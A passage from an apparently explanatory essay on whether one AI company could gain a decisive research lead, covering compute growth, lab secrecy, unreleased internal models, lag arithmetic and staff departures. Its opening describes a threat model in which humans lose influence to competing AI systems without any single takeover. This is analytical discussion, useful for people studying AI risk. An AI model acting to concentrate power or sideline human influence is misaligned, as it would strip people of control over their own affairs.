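In this scenario, no single machine or company takes over, but people could lose their influence anyway. Competition protects customers only while the competitors want something from them. Hanson's arguments are about whether one competitor pulls ahead of the others, and they leave open whether people can keep up with the competitors as a group.

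### Leads and leaks since 2025

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, but modern models learned most of theirs from text. Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, but developers have needed a great deal of both. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates, training computing power has grown 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after training have added roughly another factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 40 percent of the combined growth.

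The improvements made after training support Hanson's view that progress comes from many small innovations. They include better prompts, artificial training data, and ways to let a model use tools or compare several answers, and no single one explains most of the progress. But nearly all large language models also build on one large innovation that everybody could use, the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A company can publish a large innovation and keep many small ones secret, although the debate tended to associate large innovations with secrecy and small ones with sharing.

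Leading companies now share much less. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's findings to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that rivals lack some of Anthropic's methods and would find them valuable.

Anthropic's most capable models were private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Employees reported 12-fold productivity with the best internal model, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A company that keeps its best model private can therefore use it for research before competitors can study it.

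So far, this has not given one company a decisive lead. For instance, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that could find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI in revenue, so an early commercial lead did not last. These are only indirect signs of how close the companies' research is. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead, or that it had been behind and was catching up.

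A constant time lag matters more as progress speeds up. In the research equation, two identical companies that start six months apart stay six months apart. If their technology doubles every year, the leader's level is about 1.4 times the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's level is 64 times the follower's. Open models, which anyone can download, have usually trailed the best private ones by months, and a six-month lag makes them much worse substitutes when progress is fast than when it is slow.

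Information still leaks when people change jobs, as it did when eight of Shockley's employees founded Fairchild. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several leading researchers to start a company that aims to automate AI research. Lilian Weng, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, left it to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI.

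Automation could reduce how much knowledge leaks to competitors when employees change jobs. When an AI system does the research, what it learns can stay in its parameters and the company's records, and the system can't take that knowledge to a competitor. Rivals can still query a released model and train their own on its answers, but they can't do this with a model used only internally. If AI comes to lead most research, Hanson's case for widely shared progress will depend more on what companies choose to publish and less on employees moving between companies.
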